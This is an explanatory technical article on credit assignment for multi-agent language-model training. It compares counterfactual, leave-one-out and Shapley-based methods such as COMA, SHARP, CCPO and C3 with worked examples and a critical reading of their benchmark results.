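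Suppose one model, the Thinker, writes a plan for a maths problem and another, the Solver, writes the answer. With a shared reward, both receive the same score for the answer. Training then encourages empty plans when the Solver gets the answer right anyway, and discourages good plans when the Solver makes an arithmetic mistake.

These mistakes average out slowly. If the Solver is right 90% of the time after a good plan and 80% of the time after an empty one, training rewards an empty plan eight times out of ten. The trainer would need about 100 runs with each kind of plan before the 10-point gap is twice its standard error.

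*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of this kind on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help, yet a shared reward would have given both agents the same reward.

They also prove that subtracting the score the Solver gets without a plan doesn't change the Thinker's goal, as with the difference rewards described earlier. The Thinker's average update stays the same, so any advantage over a shared reward has to come from less noisy updates.

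### Earlier methods

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. It trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the team's future reward Q for any situation *s* and joint action *a*. An agent's credit is

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) · Q(s, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum is the average prediction over the agent's own possible actions aᵢ′, weighted by how likely it was to choose each, while the others' actions stay the same. If an agent picks between two moves with equal probability, and the critic predicts 8 for one and 4 for the other, the first move gets a credit of 2 and the second gets −2.

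Jianhong Wang and colleagues' Shapley Q-value (2020) instead averaged an agent's predicted marginal contributions over sampled groups of agents. In 2021, Jiahui Li and colleagues combined the two ideas as Shapley counterfactual credits, again using sampling to limit computation. These methods were built for games and simulations in which agents choose among simple moves. A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list, so later methods hide messages or generate new ones.

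### The cost of exact values and small samples

Each extra agent doubles the number of groups that an exact Shapley value has to cover. A team of *n* agents has 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, so three agents have 8 groups and ten have 1,024. Each group may need several runs.

The usual way to approximate Shapley credit is to draw random orders of arrival, add the agents one at a time, and average how much each agent raises the score. This estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of s/√m, where *m* is the number of orders and *s* is the standard deviation of the agent's marginal contribution across orders.

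In the earlier software team, the planner added 0, 0, 30, 40, 0 and 40 points in the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 18.3 and the standard deviation *s* is 18.6. Sampling ten orders gives a standard error of 5.9, and halving that error takes 40 orders. The planner's Shapley value is 5 points higher than the tester's, but a sample of ten orders would rank the tester higher about one time in five.

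Sampling makes little sense for a team this small. Ten orders involve 30 group scores, many of them repeats, while the exact calculation needs only seven. Sampling is more useful for larger teams. With sixteen agents, 100 orders need at most 1,600 scores, compared with 65,535 for the exact calculation.

### How SHARP assigns credit

SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy, trains one language model to play two roles. As the planner, the model splits a question into subtasks. As a worker, it carries out a subtask with tools such as web search and reports back. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), training works as follows:

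1. The system answers each question eight times.
2. Each run scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The planner and all the workers receive this score.
3. For each worker in turn, the system hides that worker's contribution, leaves the rest of the run in place, and gets a new final answer. The worker's credit is the original score minus the new one, so it is 1, 0 or −1.
4. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by an adjustable factor.
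5. Each agent also earns a small reward for making valid tool calls.
6. The system adds the three rewards with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. For each agent, it then subtracts the average over the eight runs and divides by the standard deviation.
7. A positive result makes the agent's messages from that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A cap on each update keeps the model from changing too quickly.

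The last two steps follow *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question.

Suppose all eight runs reach the right answer. A shared reward would be identical in every run, so the model would learn nothing from them. Under SHARP, a worker with valid tool calls gets 1.9 if the team needed its report and 1.0 if the report changed nothing. If the team needed the report in four of the eight runs, the worker's average reward is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.45. Training encourages the worker's messages from those four runs with a weight of 1 and discourages its messages from the other four with a weight of −1.

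Despite its name, SHARP uses leave-one-out credit for its workers. The published algorithm only removes one worker at a time from the full team, although *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes it as sampling groups of agents. Like the software team's leave-one-out credits, these credits can add up to more than the team's score when workers depend on one another, and they add up to less when workers duplicate each other's work.

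The credit also depends on a reliable answer key. In one published example, a worker found that 92% of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. It deserved credit, because the planner guessed 85% without its report. Another question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't exist yet. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classifies this worker as harmful, so the answer key evidently listed a party, and the training signal would have penalised an accurate report.

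### SHARP's scores

All the benchmarks involve finding and combining information. MuSiQue has questions that require several linked facts, GAIA-text consists of tasks for a general assistant, WebWalkerQA requires navigating websites, and FRAMES tests retrieval and factual accuracy. The systems in the table all use Qwen3-8B.

| System | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
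| One agent, trained with GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.2 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| MATPO (planner and workers, shared reward) | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

The paper reports average relative improvements of 23.66% over single-agent systems and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. In absolute terms, SHARP's average is 6.2 points above the mean of two single-agent systems and 4.0 points above the mean of four multi-agent systems. Each group includes one untrained system. The most informative comparison is with MATPO, which SHARP beats by 1.75 points.

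More than half of that lead comes from MuSiQue, the only one of the four benchmarks that SHARP trained on. Its test set has 200 questions. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of 3.8 points could be partly luck. On FRAMES the lead is only 0.2 points. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, SHARP has a higher average than its rival AceSearcher (25.7 against 22.7) but does worse on FRAMES.

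The credit calculation roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. A fairer test would also give MATPO the extra training time.

Most worker calls still made no difference to whether the answer was right. After SHARP's training, hiding the worker turned a right answer wrong in 13% of calls, up from 11%, and a wrong answer right in 4.4%, down from 5.5%. The remaining 83% or so received zero credit, which suggests that a designer who wants to cut costs could have the planner delegate much less.

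### Separate rules for success and failure

In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed an approach that uses the full Shapley formula, but only when a team succeeds. To estimate what a smaller group would have achieved, the system replays the recorded run up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and a baseline response replaces each message from a missing agent. This avoids regenerating the earlier messages, which removing an agent can't affect.

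The system then divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels each message +1 if it advances the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it does neither. If the agent did more harm than good, the labels work in reverse, and the messages that contributed most to the harm receive most of the blame.

When a team fails, the system looks for the first error instead. An earlier method for single models treats every step after the first error as wrong. In a team, this would wrongly penalise an agent that tries to repair the damage. Suppose a database agent applies the wrong filter. An analyst notices and asks for a new query, but the team still fails. The proposed method would penalise the faulty query and reward the attempted repair.

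The split between success and failure is somewhat artificial, because a negative Shapley value, like the helper's in the earlier example, already assigns blame, even when the team fails. If a careless helper brings a coder's score down from 40 to 0, the helper gets −20. The first-error rule is more useful when every group fails, since all the Shapley values are then zero. However, the first error in a run may be harmless and a later one decisive. The combination of Shapley credit and the first-error rule also remains untested.

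### Credit from one recorded run

The method by Jiang and colleagues that traces an answer back through a finished run changes what a coalition's value means. Instead of the score that group S would reach alone, a *semantic cooperative game* measures how much of the final answer the group's recorded contributions are enough to support:

V(S) = Σ ωₖ · fₖ(S).

Here ωₖ is the weight of part *k* of the answer, and fₖ(S) is 1 if S includes all the agents in at least one sufficient chain of support for that part, and 0 otherwise.

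Suppose one part of an answer is worth 60 points. Agent B supplied the evidence for it and agent E wrote it up. Agent C rephrased the evidence, but E didn't need the new wording. The trace might contain two chains, one with B and E and one with B, C and E. The method drops the longer chain because the shorter one is enough, so B and E get 30 points each and C gets none. If agents A and D each independently supported a second part worth 40 points, they would get 20 each.

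These credits equal the classical Shapley values when the trace shows everything relevant and a group's result depends only on who is in it, not on the order of work or on one message masking another. Teams of language models will often violate these conditions. In a medical benchmark test that met them, the method cost 93.3% less than estimating Shapley values by sampling.

The new definition also makes it hard to assign blame. Adding an agent to a group never reduces support, so with positive weights no agent's credit can be negative. The careless helper in the previous example would get 0 instead of −20. Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little to the answer but whose failure would have done a lot of damage. They tested their method as a way to explain finished runs, and a trainer using it as a reward would need another way to discourage harmful messages.

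### One comparison with the agent removed

CCPO, the method Li and colleagues tested on the Thinker and Solver, makes only one comparison. The Solver answers once with the Thinker's plan and once without it, and the difference in score is the Thinker's raw credit. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the results with and without the plan.

Measuring credit with a single comparison can add noise. If the Solver is right 90% of the time with a plan and 80% without, the raw credit correctly averages 0.1, but subtracting a separately sampled solo result raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25. The subtraction helps when some questions are much harder than others, but GRPO already adjusts for difficulty by comparing runs of the same question. The theorem on noise reduction compares CCPO with a raw shared reward, without GRPO's adjustment. CCPO also reshapes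 its credits before training, so the example doesn't show how noisy the final signal is.

With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across all the maths benchmarks, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. Some differences are large because the tests are small. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, OLMo 3 7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward.

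Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than training with the shared reward. Li and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence that individual credit can help, without claiming that it always does.

### Replacing a message

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare a message with others the same agent could have written. Their method, C3, therefore measures how good the message was, while CCPO measures whether the team needed the agent.

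In the main test, a Reasoner writes two plans for each problem and an Actor answers four times from each plan. Suppose the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one. The plans' average scores are ¾ and ¼, so their credits are ½ and −½. C3 scores each answer against the average of the other three from the same plan. For the first plan, a correct answer gets a credit of 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. The two plans and eight answers take ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would take sixteen.

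Removing an agent's message gives the next agent an input it may never see in normal use. Chen and colleagues show that this shifts the credit of every message the agent could have sent at that point by the same amount. The ranking of those messages doesn't change, but comparing credits between agents becomes misleading.

C3 ranked alternative messages well in the two-agent team. Its rankings, based on four continuations per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen. The correlation with the reference was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data, and two references of sixteen continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other.

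The results were much worse for longer chains. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative opening messages twice, using separate continuations each time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording hardly affects the final answer. Their variance estimates imply that each alternative would need about 65 continuations, instead of four, for half the variation in scores to reflect real differences. Any method that judges an early message by the final answer faces this problem.

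Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit. C3's advantage in training depended heavily on how much the models could write.

| MATH500 accuracy | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 88.5% |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

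The results for the short limit average five training runs, so the 8.3-point lead there is solid. But the untrained model did better with the longer limit than any trained team did with the short one, so much of C3's gain may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens, although the two tests also used different decoding settings. With the longer limit, each method had only one training run, and MAGRPO's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% after the score shown in the table. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, which is useful even if accuracy barely changes.

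According to Chen and colleagues, C3's credit is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the record of a run includes everything that affects what happens next. This is easy to arrange for maths problems, where the agents only read each other's text, but harder when agents browse changing websites or edit a database. Zhang shows that when the record omits something relevant, it may be impossible to tell from the text alone even whether an action helped or harmed. Companies that pool their agents would also have to share prompts, memory and tool results to make replays exact, and competitors may well refuse.

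### Separating the Shapley formula from individual credit

None of these training experiments isolates the benefit of the Shapley formula. SHARP, CCPO and C3 each compare an agent's contribution with one kind of alternative instead of averaging it over all groups of agents.

| Method | What it compares | Closest trained rival | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Answers with and without one worker | MATPO | 1.75 on average |
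| CCPO | Answers with and without a plan | Shared reward with GRPO | 1.0 to 2.2 on MATH500 |
| C3 | One message and its alternatives | MAGRPO | 8.3 or 0.5 on MATH500 |

These gains can't be used to rank the three methods. SHARP was tested on search questions and the other two on maths problems. CCPO and C3 both use MATH500 and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but CCPO starts from a base model and C3 from a version already trained to follow instructions. That version scored 88.5% before C3's training began, higher than the 79.4% CCPO reached with its Qwen3 model.

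SHARP's paper reports MuSiQue scores of 47.0 without individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for workers only, and 50.8 with both. These results support giving agents individual credit, but they don't compare different credit formulas. The score without credit is identical to MATPO's, so it is unclear whether the researchers separately trained a version of SHARP without credit that kept its tool reward and its separate averages for each agent. Those averages could matter on their own, as Zhang describes another system, Dr. MAS, that improved maths results by using them.

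True Shapley credit could also make training worse. Suppose a Solver scores 50 alone and 90 with a planner, and the planner scores 0 alone. Their Shapley values are 70 and 20. Now suppose the Solver learns to ignore the planner and scores 80 either way. Its Shapley value rises to 80, although the team's score has fallen from 90 to 80. This happens because half of the Solver's credit depends on how well it does alone, which is irrelevant if the two always work together. Its leave-one-out credit would have fallen with the team's score.

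Leave-one-out credit gives two agents nothing when they find the same essential fact, so both might learn to stop looking. Their credit would recover once the team started failing, but training could swing back and forth. Shapley credit would keep rewarding both agents, even though their work is duplicated. An experiment with three agents could show which problem matters more by comparing a shared reward, leave-one-out credit and Shapley credit with the same models and computing budget. It would need scores for only seven groups per question.

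Few researchers are working on such questions. Zhang's survey of papers from January 2024 to July 2026 includes 56 methods whose main contribution is assigning credit in language-model training, and only four (7%) count as multi-agent. CCPO and C3 are not among the four, and including them would raise the share to 11%. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists C3 as the only method in its collection that tests alternatives to individual messages.

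Repeated training runs are also uncommon. Zhang examined 42 of the papers in detail, and only nine of the 27 on tool-using or multi-agent systems reported repeating their training. For the other 18, it is hard to tell whether a gain of one or two points would appear again.
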